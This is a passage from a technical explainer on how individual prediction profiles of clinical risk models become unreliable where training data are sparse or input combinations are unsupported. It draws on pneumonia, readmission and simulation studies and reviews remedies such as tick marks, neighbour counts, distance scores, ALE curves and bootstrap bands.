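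Among the standard methods, those that extended the trend in a straight line made large errors much less often than those that kept the prediction flat. Shen and Meinshausen suggest that the relationships beyond the cut-off may have been fairly close to straight. This is a modest reason to be suspicious of plateaus. But the tests hid at least 30% of the data, whereas a laboratory value's tail may contain 1%, and risk, unlike most quantities, cannot exceed 100%.

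Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, ran a similar comparison on simulated data, with 1,000 observations and 50 repetitions for each of three curves. An ordinary random forest again gave flat predictions. A local linear forest, which fits a straight line in each neighbourhood, did significantly better on all three curves but could not follow a parabola or a cubic. Engression and their own method, progression, followed these curves more closely, though engression seemed too shallow on the cubic and progression too steep on the parabola. Progression assumes that the relationship becomes nearly straight at the edge of the data after a suitable rescaling. Both methods improve on the standard ones by adding an assumption, and Buriticá and Engelke say that no method is best in all applications.

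The real relationship may also change beyond the data. *Extreme Treatment Effect* (Bodik, 2024) gives the example of rain running into a river. The ground absorbs much of a light or moderate rainfall, but in a severe storm a larger share reaches the river, so a line fitted to ordinary days would underestimate the flood. Organs can fail in a similar way, working well up to a point and then badly.

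### The pneumonia age curve

The pneumonia model in which Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern also has a curve for age. The patients were 18 to 106 years old, and most were between 60 and 90. To see how stable the curve was, the team fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the training data and drew error bars one standard deviation above and below the curve.

The curve is flat up to age 50, and over that range age subtracts 0.27 from the log-odds of death. The curve then rises slowly to 66 and quickly after that. Age contributes nothing at 70, adds 0.20 at 82 and adds 0.35 at 86. The model has some terms that combine two inputs, such as age and cancer, so a patient's own profile can differ from this curve.

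Four details stand out at the upper end:

- **A small jump at 67.** The error bars are fairly tight here, so the jump may be real. Many patients would have retired at around 65, which could have changed their activity, their insurance and how soon they sought care.
- **Another jump at 86.** Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, consciously or not. But the error bars are larger from this age on, and the jump may be an artefact.
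- **No further rise after about 85.** Treatment may work equally well at all ages above this, or other illnesses may be the more likely cause of death. Or the risk does rise and the model failed to learn it.
- **A drop above 100.** Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, because very few patients were 95 or older. They also mention that people who live past 100 may be unusually robust.

From 90 to 106, the error bars are wide enough to be consistent with a constant risk, so overfitting is the better explanation for the drop. The lack of a rise after 85 is harder to judge. The model builds its curves from small trees, whose predictions tend to flatten where patients are scarce, which could easily account for the plateau above 95. Scarcity is a weaker explanation between 85 and 90, where there were still plenty of patients.

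The profile for a 101-year-old with pneumonia would show a lower predicted risk at 101 than at 95. A doctor who took this literally might send the 101-year-old home. In a later set of slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana presents the drop as a problem to fix by forcing the curve never to fall with age.

The team also fitted a spline model to the same patients. Its curve rises with age but lacks the finer detail of their own curve, and its overall accuracy is closer to that of logistic regression. They conclude that the extra detail probably reflects real structure. That is reasonable for ages with many patients, but better overall accuracy is very weak evidence about the curve for the few patients over 95.

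### Errors, limits and codes

Incorrect records cause some of the strange shapes at the ends of the curve. A few errors hardly matter in the middle of the range, where correct values outnumber them, but at the ends they can make up a large share of the data.

Mixed units are a common cause of falsely extreme values. Many countries report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and a healthy 1.2 mg/dL is 106 in those units. Suppose we add eight patients with normal kidneys to the invented data, with creatinine recorded as about 106, and one of them died. The tree's top leaf would then hold 20 patients, 7 of whom died, so its prediction would fall from 0.50 to 0.35.

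The logistic model would be affected more than the tree. With a weight of 0.6, it would predict almost certain death for all eight patients. Since seven survived, fitting would push the weight towards zero and flatten the curve for every patient at every creatinine value, whereas the tree's error is limited to creatinine values above 4.0.

A creatinine of 106 mg/dL is easy to spot as an error, but 1.2 mistyped as 12 looks like severe kidney failure and may pass every check. At the low end, a normal blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L looks like a medical emergency if it is stored as 5.5 mg/dL. Red blood cells that burst in the sample tube release potassium, so a healthy patient can have an alarming result. All these errors assign dangerous values to low-risk patients, which makes the curve understate the risk at its ends.

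Limits on recorded values cause a different distortion. Some laboratory machines report anything above their upper limit as the limit itself, so the last point on the curve combines moderately and extremely abnormal results. Under a common US standard for sharing health records, data holders group all ages over 89 together. A model trained on such records cannot learn how risk differs between ages 91 and 101, even if the curve shows a difference.

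Developers may add limits of their own. If the preprocessing replaces every creatinine above 4.4 with 4.4, even a logistic regression's curve is flat above that value, and A's predicted risk stays at 0.61 from 4.4 to 9.0. Caruana and colleagues' logistic regression took age in ten bands chosen by medical experts, and because the last band was 89 and over, its curve had to be flat from 89 on.

The lowest number in a column may be a code for a missing result, like the heart rates of zero described earlier. Most patients in the pneumonia data have a blood urea nitrogen of 0 because they weren't tested, and the model predicts a lower risk for them. A profile that runs down to 0 therefore ends at a value that means "not tested", and the part of the line between 0 and the lowest real result doesn't correspond to any patients.

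### Who has extreme values

Even when every value is correct, people at the extremes may differ from other patients in ways that affect their risk more than the value itself does. In the same hospital readmission study by Caruana and colleagues, which had 195,901 patients in its training data, a few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Many of the people with that many visits are dialysis patients, who come once or twice a week and receive regular care. If an ordinary patient's profile extends to 150 visits, that end of the curve reflects how dialysis patients fare.

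The low end of the age curve in that study has a similar explanation. For babies up to two months old, age subtracts 0.04 from the log-odds of readmission, a larger effect than the 0.03 it adds for people aged 90 and above. Newborns are fragile, but hospitals keep those who seem at risk, so the ones sent home are mostly healthy. Infants between 3 and 15 months have a slightly raised risk.

Bodik describes how selection can badly distort an analysis of high doses. If an analyst looks only at patients above some threshold, they might all be men, and the analyst would learn little about women. Many people with creatinine values around 8 have lived with kidney failure for years. At the high end of the curve, the prediction for someone whose kidneys have just failed may be based largely on these long-term patients.

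Testing affects which patients appear in the data. If doctors order a test only when they are worried, a mildly abnormal result comes from someone who already looked ill, while routine screening finds the same result in people who feel well. The sickest patients may also die before anyone takes a blood sample, in which case the recorded extreme values come from patients who survived long enough to be tested.

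With 1,200 patients above 4.0 instead of 12, the interval at that end of the curve would be narrower. But if the data had the same mix of errors and long-term dialysis patients, the curve there would still be misleading for a newly ill patient.

### Why overall accuracy does not help

Developers usually report how well a model ranks patients and how closely its predicted risks match the observed ones. Both measures average over all patients, so the few with extreme values barely affect them.

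AUC is the proportion of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Suppose that 176 of the 1,000 invented patients died, including 6 of the 12 with values above 4.0. There are then 176 × 824, or about 145,000, such pairs. Suppose also that a model ranks those 12 patients above everyone else. Raising their predicted risks from 0.50 to 0.93 would keep them there, so only the 36 pairs within the group could be affected, and AUC could change by at most about 0.0002.

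Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, is only a little more sensitive. Predicting 0.93 instead of 0.50 for the 12 patients adds about five expected deaths, which raises the average predicted risk from 17.6% to 18.1%. Developers often also sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into tenths, and compare predicted with observed risk in each tenth. The change would raise the average prediction in the top tenth by about 5 percentage points, but with 100 patients in that group, chance alone can move the observed risk by 10 points in either direction.

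Of the pneumonia models, the logistic regression gave a flat predicted risk from age 89, while the additive model with pairwise terms gave a risk that dropped above 100. Their AUCs were 0.843 and 0.858, respectively. That difference reflects how the models handle all 46 inputs across 4,352 test patients, so it doesn't show which is closer to the truth at age 101. The networks in Ulmer and colleagues' experiment had AUCs of about 0.85, yet their predictions became more certain when an input was 10 times too large.

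A separate test set does not solve this, because it usually has the same gaps as the training data. Among 300 new patients like those in the invented dataset, about four would have a creatinine above 4.0, and most likely none would be near 8.0.

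## Can the value be common and the patient still be unlike anyone in the data?

Yes, each of a patient's values can be common even if hardly anyone has them together. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 95/60 mmHg, which means the systolic pressure (the peak with each heartbeat) is 95 and the diastolic pressure (the low point between beats) is 60. A profile over diastolic pressure keeps the systolic pressure at 95 and varies the diastolic pressure up to about 110. Plenty of people with hypertension have a diastolic pressure of 100, but nobody has 95/100, because the low point can't be above the peak.

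The records of 1,000 invented patients might look like this:

| | Diastolic below 90 | Diastolic 90 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic below 110 | 150 | 0 |
| Systolic 110 or above | 650 | 200 |

The data include 200 patients with a diastolic pressure of 90 or above, but all of them have a systolic pressure of at least 110. If the two pressures were unrelated, we would expect about 30 of them to have a systolic pressure below 110. For the patient at 95/60, the data probably run out well before a diastolic pressure of 90, since 95/80 is already an unusual reading, although 80 is among the most common diastolic pressures. The unsupported part of a curve can therefore begin in the middle of the input's range, where patients are most numerous.

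A clinician will probably notice an impossible combination, such as a blood pressure of 95/100. A combination that makes medical sense but is missing from the training data is harder to notice. If a hospital sends young adults with kidney failure to another unit, its records can contain young patients and patients with a creatinine of 5, but no young patients with a creatinine of 5. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers missing but sensible combinations a more important problem than absurd ones, such as a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kg. That seems right, because medical knowledge alone won't reveal that the sensible ones are missing.

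More inputs make gaps in the data more likely. Dividing each of 20 inputs into "low" and "high" gives over a million combinations, and 1,000 patients can cover at most one in a thousand of them. Many of the gaps will be harmless, because the model may barely use some of the inputs, but nobody could check them all by eye.

### The empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a gap of this kind. The outcome follows the formula

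Y = 10X₁² + 1(X₂ ≥ 0) + noise

where the middle term adds 1 if X₂ is zero or positive, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the possible combinations form a square with four quadrants. Each of the 1,000 observations had an equal chance of landing in any of three quadrants. None could land in the fourth, where both inputs are positive.

About a third of the observations have a positive X₁ and about a third have a positive X₂, so neither histogram shows a gap. The correlation between the inputs is about −0.36, which few analysts would worry about, even though a quarter of the square contains no observations.

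The team fitted a random forest and drew each observation's profile over X₁, with a dot at the observed value. In a separate plot of the observations with positive X₂, all the dots were in the left half, where X₁ is negative. The lines still continued into the right half, where they rose roughly in proportion to X₁², as though the forest had been trained on observations with X₁ and X₂ both positive.

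The only training observations with a positive X₁ have a negative X₂, so the predicted rise must come from them. This rise resembles the formula, but the training data would have been the same if the outcome in the empty quadrant had been flat or falling. Goldstein and colleagues say that whether extrapolating this way is desirable depends on the application, and that other algorithms would probably extrapolate differently.

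The gap was visible because the plot had hundreds of dots and its curves were coloured by X₂. A profile for one patient has only one dot, so it would not show the same gap.

### Young people with thick skin folds

The same problem occurs with real data in the diabetes model described earlier, a random forest with seven inputs trained on 332 Pima Indians. The forest misclassified 22% of people when each person's prediction came only from trees trained without that person (the out-of-bag error). Always predicting "no diabetes" would have misclassified 33%, since 109 of the 332 had diabetes, so the forest had learned something useful.

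The forest's steepest profiles over skin-fold thickness belonged mainly to younger people, for whom a thick skin fold was an extrapolation. The out-of-bag error doesn't reflect this extrapolation because it is calculated only from predictions at people's real values, not at a thick skin fold that a young person doesn't have. A young patient who saw one of these curves might conclude, on very little evidence, that putting on weight was especially dangerous for them.

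The paper mentions the extrapolation only in a footnote, so it is easy to miss. The main text presents the variety of curves as a sign of a more elaborate model. The paper is more explicit about extrapolation in its neural network for 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted quality falls as pH rises, then turns upwards where there are no data points. The team suspects that the upward trend among stronger wines is responsible.

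### Where the prediction comes from

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain how a forest makes predictions in such gaps. Their criticism applies to every method that changes one input and leaves the others alone. This includes profiles and permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the patients and measures how much accuracy falls. They note that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

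In one of their simulations, the outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, so the data lie along a diagonal and two corners of the square are nearly empty. They trained random forests on 200 points and repeated this 100 times. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended more or less on x₁ alone. In the empty corners, the predictions depended on both inputs, so a profile over x₂ that reached one of those corners would slope even though x₂ has no effect.

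This happens because every tree must assign even a corner with no data to some leaf, and the leaf's prediction is the average of real observations from elsewhere. Depending on where the tree split, those observations resemble the hypothetical case in x₁ or x₂, but not both. The forest averages the predictions of many such trees.

*Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the example of a 40-year-old with 45 years of work experience. A flexible model will most likely predict either the average salary of 40-year-olds or the average salary of people with 45 years' experience. Similarly, for a patient with a blood pressure of 95/100, one tree in a forest might return the risk of patients with low systolic pressure and another the risk of patients with high diastolic pressure. The forest's prediction would fall between the two and might suit neither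 group.

When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of the same kind, the networks' predictions varied more the farther they were from the data. Refitting a network may therefore change its profile considerably, whereas a forest's profile is likely to be distorted in much the same way each time. Linear models gave correct curves at any correlation, but only because the true relationship was linear. As with extreme values, the form of the model determines the shape of the curve where data are missing.

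### Two equally good forests

Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, show that a model can be nearly as accurate as possible and still give badly wrong partial dependence curves. They generated 50 datasets of 200 observations each, in which two inputs were almost equal and the outcome was X₁ + X₂² plus noise. In cross-validation, a neural network explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variation in the outcome, and the most any model could be expected to explain was about 97.2%. Yet on many of the datasets, its partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. Those curves are averages of individual profiles, so many of the profiles must have been wrong too.

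Grömping's simulation shows the same problem with individual curves. She generated 2,000 observations of two inputs with a correlation of −0.9, then fitted two random forests that differed only in whether each split considered one randomly chosen input or both. Each forest explained 95.3% of the variation in the training data. She then compared predictions with the true values over a full grid of input combinations, including the corners with no data. The mean squared error was 336 for the forest that considered one input per split, 133 for the forest that considered both, and 0.04 for a linear model of the correct form.

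In the first forest, the individual profiles rose slightly near their dots and fell almost everywhere else. The true profile, given by the formula that generated the data, was a rising straight line for about 99% of the observations. A reader would therefore have got the direction right from the part of a curve next to its dot, but wrong from the curve as a whole. Grömping concludes that when inputs are strongly correlated, profiles from flexible models will often be meaningless over much of the range.

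Padmanabhan and colleagues advise clinical researchers to interpret these plots within the bounds of the observed data. This is good advice, but checking each input's bounds separately would miss every example in this section. A table of correlations helps only somewhat. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out that two strongly dependent inputs can have a correlation near zero, because the usual coefficient measures only straight-line relationships. They recommend adding at least one measure that detects other kinds of dependence.

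### Curves that follow the data

Two other curves avoid most unsupported combinations by averaging over patients who really had values close to the one in question.

The first is the conditional profile, whose value at a creatinine of 3 is the average prediction for patients whose creatinine is about 3. Inputs correlated with creatinine also change along this curve, so it can slope even when the model ignores creatinine.

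The second is the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve, which Apley and Zhu introduced. To draw one for creatinine, a program:

1. Divides the range into short intervals, such as 1.0 to 1.2.
2. Takes the patients whose real creatinine is in an interval, and predicts each one's risk with creatinine at the interval's lower end and again at its upper end.
3. Averages the differences between the two predictions.
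4. Adds up these averages from left to right, and shifts the whole curve so that its average is zero.

The program changes each patient's creatinine by no more than the width of one interval, so a patient with a creatinine of 1.1 has no influence on the curve's slope at 4. Because the program uses differences between predictions for the same patient, the curve also leaves out most of the effect of urea being higher in patients with higher creatinine.

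*Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* gives an example of how far apart these curves can be. The model is f = (x₁ + 1) × x₂, and the two inputs always have the same value, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two tests of the same substance would behave roughly like this. The table gives each curve's height at three values of x₁. The ALE curve starts at zero instead of being centred.

| Curve | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
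|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of the observation with both inputs at 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Profile of the observation with both inputs at −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional profile | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

One of the two individual profiles is a rising straight line and the other a falling one. Over all the observations, such lines cancel out, so the partial dependence curve is flat. The conditional profile gives the predictions for observations that exist, so at x₁ = 1 it gives the prediction with x₂ also at 1. The ALE curve falls and then rises because a small increase in x₁ lowers the prediction where x₂ is negative and raises it where x₂ is positive.

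With real data, the choice of curve can affect whether the result makes sense. Apley and Zhu trained a neural network to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from 11 inputs, several of them closely related, such as month, temperature and "feels like" temperature. The partial dependence curve kept rising with the "feels like" temperature past 40 °C. The ALE curve for the same network rose until about 26 °C and then fell, which is much more plausible.

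ALE programs can still create unrealistic patients if the intervals are wide. *RHALE* (2023) describes a variant that avoids this by using the model's slope at each real observation, but the variant requires a smooth model, which rules out decision trees. Grömping's objection is more basic. In her simulation with the true formula, every observation's profile and the partial dependence curve are straight lines, but the ALE curve bends. When two correlated inputs interact, part of the interaction ends up in the ALE curve for one of them. She therefore considers ALE plots defective and prefers partial dependence plots with the individual profiles and dots added.

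This dispute matters less for someone looking at one patient, because none of the averages describes that patient. In the table, the ALE curve has the shape of neither profile. Each patient contributes to it only the short piece of their profile that crosses the interval containing their observed value. Apley and Zhu themselves warn against reading an ALE curve as the result of fixing one input and varying the other over its whole range, which is the result a clinician asking a what-if question wants to see. The curve describes how the model responds to small changes among patients typical at each value, and those patients differ along the curve.

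### The curve is still true of the model

Defenders of the ordinary profile can reply that it is correct at every point. If the curve shows a risk of 40% for a patient at 95/100, the model does return 40% for those inputs. Molnar and colleagues describe methods that vary one input independently of the others as true to the model but not to the data.

It can be useful to know what a model predicts for patients unlike anyone in its data. A nurse may enter the two blood pressures in the wrong order, and most software will accept them and return a risk. A profile shows how much the mistake could change that risk. A hospital that adopts the model may also have patients unlike those in the training data, and it will want to know what the model predicts for them before anyone relies on it. Molnar and colleagues accept that extrapolation can be the correct choice when the aim is to study how sensitive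 a model is outside its data.

*Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* takes the opposite view for its example. It argues that each observation's profile should be undefined everywhere except at the observed value, because the two inputs are always equal. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) is nearly as strict. It considers individual curves most appropriate when the inputs are independent, which would rule out almost every profile in medicine, where hardly any two inputs are independent.

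The strict view goes too far for a single patient. Although creatinine and urea are correlated, many patients with the same urea will have a somewhat higher or lower creatinine. The profile is reasonable across those values and becomes doubtful beyond them. The reply is correct, but it doesn't help a clinician who wants to know the risk of patients like this one. Each of Grömping's two forests has profiles that describe it accurately. The forests fit the training data equally well but differ greatly where there are no data, so the clinician couldn't use those data to decide which to believe.

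### Keeping one patient's curve near the data

The most direct remedy is to cut the curve off, or draw it in a different style, where the value no longer fits the patient's other inputs. Hooker and Mentch draw the supported part of each ICE curve as a solid line, which was easy because they had generated the data and knew which combinations were likely. With real patients, one has to estimate which combinations are likely.

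Shortening a curve to the range the data support works for one patient but not for an average. Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging only the supported parts of everyone's profiles, as does Grömping. Different patients would contribute at a creatinine of 1 than at 4, so the average would include the differences between those patients, much as a conditional profile does.

Grömping instead groups the observations by an input correlated with the one being varied, averages the full profiles within each group, and draws each average only over the values of the varied input that occur in that group. In data on 392 cars, predicted fuel economy fell steeply with engine size among the cars with the least horsepower and hardly at all among those with the most. A clinician could similarly look up the average creatinine curve for patients whose urea values fall in the same quarter as their own patient's.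 That curve would be less personal than a profile, but much less of it would be extrapolated.

Some software calculates another kind of curve for a patient. The manual for Biecek's R package, *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, lists a function for "Local Conditional Expectation profiles". The function takes the model's training data as well as the patient's row.

Several papers from 2026 also propose ways to keep altered cases realistic, though none draws an ordinary profile for a patient. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose restricted versions of ALE plots, which are still average curves, and report that their strategies reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

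*P²CE* (2026) searches for counterfactual explanations, which are changes to a person's inputs that would alter the model's decision, and checks whether each altered case is an outlier. The check uses trees that split the data. A case unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits, so a short path through the trees suggests an outlier. The same test could be run at every point on a profile.

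The paper also notes that a small change can take a case outside the data and a larger one can bring it back. This could easily happen with creatinine. Suppose the 30-year-olds in a dataset either have healthy kidneys, with values near 1, or are on dialysis, with values near 8. A healthy 30-year-old's profile would then have some support near 1 and near 8 but none in between. Cutting the curve at the first gap would discard the supported upper part, and keeping everything between the lowest and highest supported values would include the gap.

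Another approach is to change related inputs together. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* shifts neighbouring wavelengths in the spectra of distant planets as a group. Changing one wavelength at a time can produce a noisier response. The paper first tested the method on a physics-based analysis, where there was an independent expectation of which wavelengths should matter, and the results agreed with it for the gases that the analysis could measure well. The method depends on knowing how the inputs move together, which is known from physics in the case of spectra.

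For blood pressure, we could raise both numbers by the same amount, so that the patient at 95/60 moves to 135/100 instead of 95/100. Many real patients have a pressure like 135/100, so some evidence supports the model's prediction for them. But the resulting curve shows how predicted risk changes when both pressures rise, and we have to label it that way. It can't show how much of that change comes from the diastolic pressure.

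## How can one find and mark the part of the curve that the data support?

Six checks can separate the supported part of a profile from the rest. The table lists them in order of effort.

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick marks or a histogram under the curve | The input's values in the training data | Sparse ranges and gaps in one input | Unsupported combinations |
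| Cutting the axis at percentiles | Two numbers | The far ends | Gaps inside the range, unsupported combinations |
| Counting similar patients | Training records | Sparse ranges, and gaps in combinations of a few inputs | Combinations with inputs left out of the count |
| A distance or outlier score | Training records and a measure of distance | Unusual combinations of many inputs | An extreme value in one input, if the others outweigh it |
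| Refitting on bootstrap samples | Training records and the code that built the model | Parts of the curve that depend on a few patients | Errors that all the refits share |
| Overlaying several model types | Several models | Parts that depend on the type of model | Errors in the data, which all the models learn |

None of the six detects confounding or bad records. A creatinine of 1.2 mistyped as 12 adds a tick mark like any other.

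### Tick marks and cuts

The simplest check is a row of tick marks under the curve, one for each training patient. In the invented dataset, 900 ticks fall below a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL, 88 between 2.0 and 4.0, and 12 between 4.0 and 9.0. A reader can see that few training patients support the right side of patient A's curve.

Ticks work best where patients are few, and they are better than a histogram for judging the ends of a curve. Below 2.0, the 900 patients share at most 150 distinct values, so their ticks merge into a solid bar that would look much the same with 300 patients. A histogram shows such differences in number, but it can make the tail too small to see. If the tallest bar stands for 300 patients and is 5 centimetres high, a bar for one patient is less than 0.2 millimetres high.

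The `show_rugs` function in the *ingredients* package (manual by Biecek and Baniecki) adds ticks only for the patients whose profiles the user has calculated, so a plot of A's profile alone gets a single tick, at 1.2. To mark the training data, the user has to calculate profiles for a sample of training patients too, or add the ticks separately.

Ordinary ticks represent patients of every age, but patient A is 70. Drawing ticks only for patients aged 60 to 80 takes almost no extra work and reveals some combinations of age and the plotted input that the data don't support.

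Cutting the axis is even easier. If the 95th percentile of creatinine is 2.6, a cut there ends A's curve at a risk of 0.35. This keeps the point where the curve crosses a 30% treatment threshold, at 2.25, but omits the range of the 50 patients with the highest creatinine. A cut at the 99th percentile, 4.4, ends the curve at 0.61 and leaves 10 patients beyond it.

A percentile marks off a share of the patients, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many patients that share contains. In a dataset of 100,000 patients with the same distribution, 1,000 would have a creatinine above 4.4, and there would be little reason to stop the curve there. It seems better to cut the curve where a fixed number of patients lie beyond the cut. If that number is 20, the cut in the invented data would fall at about 3.6.

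Codes for missing results have to be removed before percentiles are used to trim the curve. In the pneumonia data, untested blood urea nitrogen is recorded as 0, and this is common enough that the 5th percentile is also 0, so trimming the curve below that percentile removes nothing.

### Counting similar patients

A count asks how many training patients resemble the hypothetical patient at each point on the curve. For A, similar could mean a creatinine within 20% of the grid value and an age within 10 years of 70. The invented data might give these counts:

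| Creatinine | Similar patients | A's predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 220 | 0.185 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 0.27 |
| 3.0 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 4.0 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 5.0 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 8.0 | 0 | 0.93 |

The count can fall to zero in the middle of the range and rise again, so it also shows gaps that trimming only the ends of the curve would miss.

Choosing which inputs must match is difficult. A's model has only two inputs, but in a model with 20, hardly any patients would match on all of them. If three further yes-or-no requirements each removed half of the patients, only about one of the 10 at a creatinine of 4.0 would remain. A reasonable compromise is to match on the two or three inputs most closely related to the one being varied. For creatinine, these might be age, urea and whether the patient is on dialysis. Someone with medical knowledge should choose these inputs, and the plot should list them.

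### Distances and neighbours

A distance score avoids the choice by combining all the inputs in one number. *Local-diagnostics Plots*, another chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, uses the Gower distance, which is the average of one term per input. For a numeric input, the term is the difference between the two patients' values divided by the input's range in the data. For a categorical input, it is 0 if the patients match and 1 if they differ.

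One can score each point on a profile by the distance from that altered copy of the patient to the nearest training patient, but averaging the distance over all inputs dilutes a large change in one of them. Moving creatinine from 1.2 to 8.0 covers 80% of its range, yet in a 20-input model it adds only 0.8 / 20 = 0.04 to the distance, less than the 0.05 added by a difference in sex. The nearest neighbour of a man with a creatinine of 8.0 could therefore be a man with healthy kidneys, and the short distance would make that part of the curve look supported by the data.

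The chapter acknowledges that the Gower distance ignores both correlations and the importance of each input. For models with many inputs, it suggests using the proximity measure from random forests instead, which is based on how often two patients end up in the same leaf and so takes importance into account. However, a forest sends creatinine values of 8 and 80 to the same leaves, so proximity can't tell them apart either. A team that uses any such score should also check the varied input on its own.

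Predictions far from the data are also not always poor. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, simulated outcomes that depended on only one of several inputs and sorted new cases by their distance to the nearest training case. Prediction errors stayed low for the closest 50%, which were the cases inside the data, and then rose sharply. When they sorted the cases by a score that also took into account how the outcome varied with each input, errors stayed low for about 75%, because some of the distant cases were unusual only in ways that did not affect the outcome.

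Biecek and Burzykowski instead use neighbours to check how the model performs on real patients like the one in question. They find that about 20 neighbours often work well, and they draw two plots.

The local-fidelity plot compares the model's errors (observed outcome minus prediction) for the neighbours with its errors for everyone else. In an example on apartment prices, the errors centre on zero for the whole dataset but on about 500 for one apartment's 25 neighbours, so the model's predicted prices for similar apartments are too low.

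The local-stability plot shows the profiles of the patient and the neighbours, with a vertical bar at each neighbour for the prediction error. If the curves lie close together, the prediction is stable under small changes in the patient's inputs. Parallel curves suggest that the model is additive in that region. Bars that mostly point the same way suggest that the model predicts too high or too low for such patients.

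The plots can give conflicting results depending on the number of neighbours used. For Henry, the 47-year-old Titanic passenger, the errors of 100 neighbours lean slightly positive, which suggests his predicted chance of survival is too low. With 10 neighbours, most of the errors are negative, which suggests it is too high. According to the chapter, these plots lack objective measures and are mainly suited to exploration.

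Errors are also harder to judge for risk models, because each patient either dies or survives. If A's 20 neighbours all have a predicted risk of about 0.185, we would expect 3.7 deaths, but anything from one to seven would be unremarkable. So 20 neighbours are enough to detect only a large error. The errors should also come from patients outside the training data, since a flexible model can fit its training patients misleadingly well.

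The neighbours of the real patient A have creatinine values near 1.2, so both plots check the model only around the dot. Checking the curve at 4.0 would require finding neighbours of the copy of A with creatinine changed to 4.0, and they may be few or quite unlike A.

### Refitting the model

The training patients are one sample from a larger population, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different model. The bootstrap imitates this:

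1. Draw 1,000 patients at random from the 1,000 in the training data, replacing each after it is drawn, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole development of the model on this new sample, including any selection of inputs.
3. Draw A's profile with the new model.
4. Repeat these steps a few hundred times or more, and shade the middle 95% of the predicted risks at each grid value.

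Each bootstrap sample has a 37% chance of leaving out the only patient with a creatinine of 9.0. If that patient strongly affects the curve, the refitted curves will diverge.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend that developers quantify the uncertainty of individual predictions, and say the bootstrap can do this for any type of model. They illustrate it with deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. A model built on 40,830 patients gave fairly stable predictions. A model built the same way on 500 of those patients gave one person a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. These predictions use patients' real values. A profile also includes predictions at values the patient doesn't have, and the team notes that uncertainty is greater for less common combinations of inputs.

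The choice of model makes a large difference too. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times on simulated data and measured the width of the middle 95% of each person's predictions. For people whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5, the average widths were:

| | Logistic regression | Two-layer neural network |
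|---|---|---|
| New sample of 500 patients each time | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| New sample of 5,000 patients each time | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Same 500 patients, new random seed | 0 | 0.14 |

The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the patients. Miller and Blume call its effect comparable to that of new data, which seems overstated, since the figures are 0.14 for the seed and 0.49 for new data. The seed's effect is still large enough to matter, and a bootstrap that kept the same seed throughout could miss some of it. The two models were almost equally accurate overall, at about 73%. The comparison favours logistic regression, since the simulated outcomes came from a logistic formula.

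For patient A, suppose the refitted logistic models give creatinine a weight between 0.4 and 0.8, and give A a risk between 0.16 and 0.22 at the observed value. If these two quantities vary independently, the band looks like this:

| Creatinine | A's predicted risk | Middle 95% of refits | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.185 | 0.16 to 0.22 | 0.4 |
| 4.0 | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.69 | 1.2 |
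| 8.0 | 0.93 | 0.78 to 0.98 | 2.7 |
| 15.0 | 0.999 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 5.4 |

The band is informative at creatinine values where there are patients. Based on the band, A's curve could cross the 30% threshold at a creatinine anywhere between about 1.9 and 2.9.

The average of the bootstrap refits can differ from the original curve. Riley and colleagues describe a man whose risk of prostate cancer was 0.051 under the original model, just above his biopsy threshold of 0.05, while the average across the refits was 0.047, below it. They prefer the average as an estimate of risk. However, the main line of a profile should show the model that the clinician is using, because otherwise the patient's dot will not match the predicted risk on the screen.

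Many hospitals can't draw a band because they have neither the training data nor the code. Riley and colleagues suggest that developers release extra material, such as all their bootstrap models. For an ordinary logistic regression, the table of variances and covariances of the weights is enough to draw the band. Developers who find a wide band could then try the method in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*.

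 This 2026 paper notes that averaging predictions across bootstrapped models reduces the variation between them.

### Why the band can be narrow where there are no data

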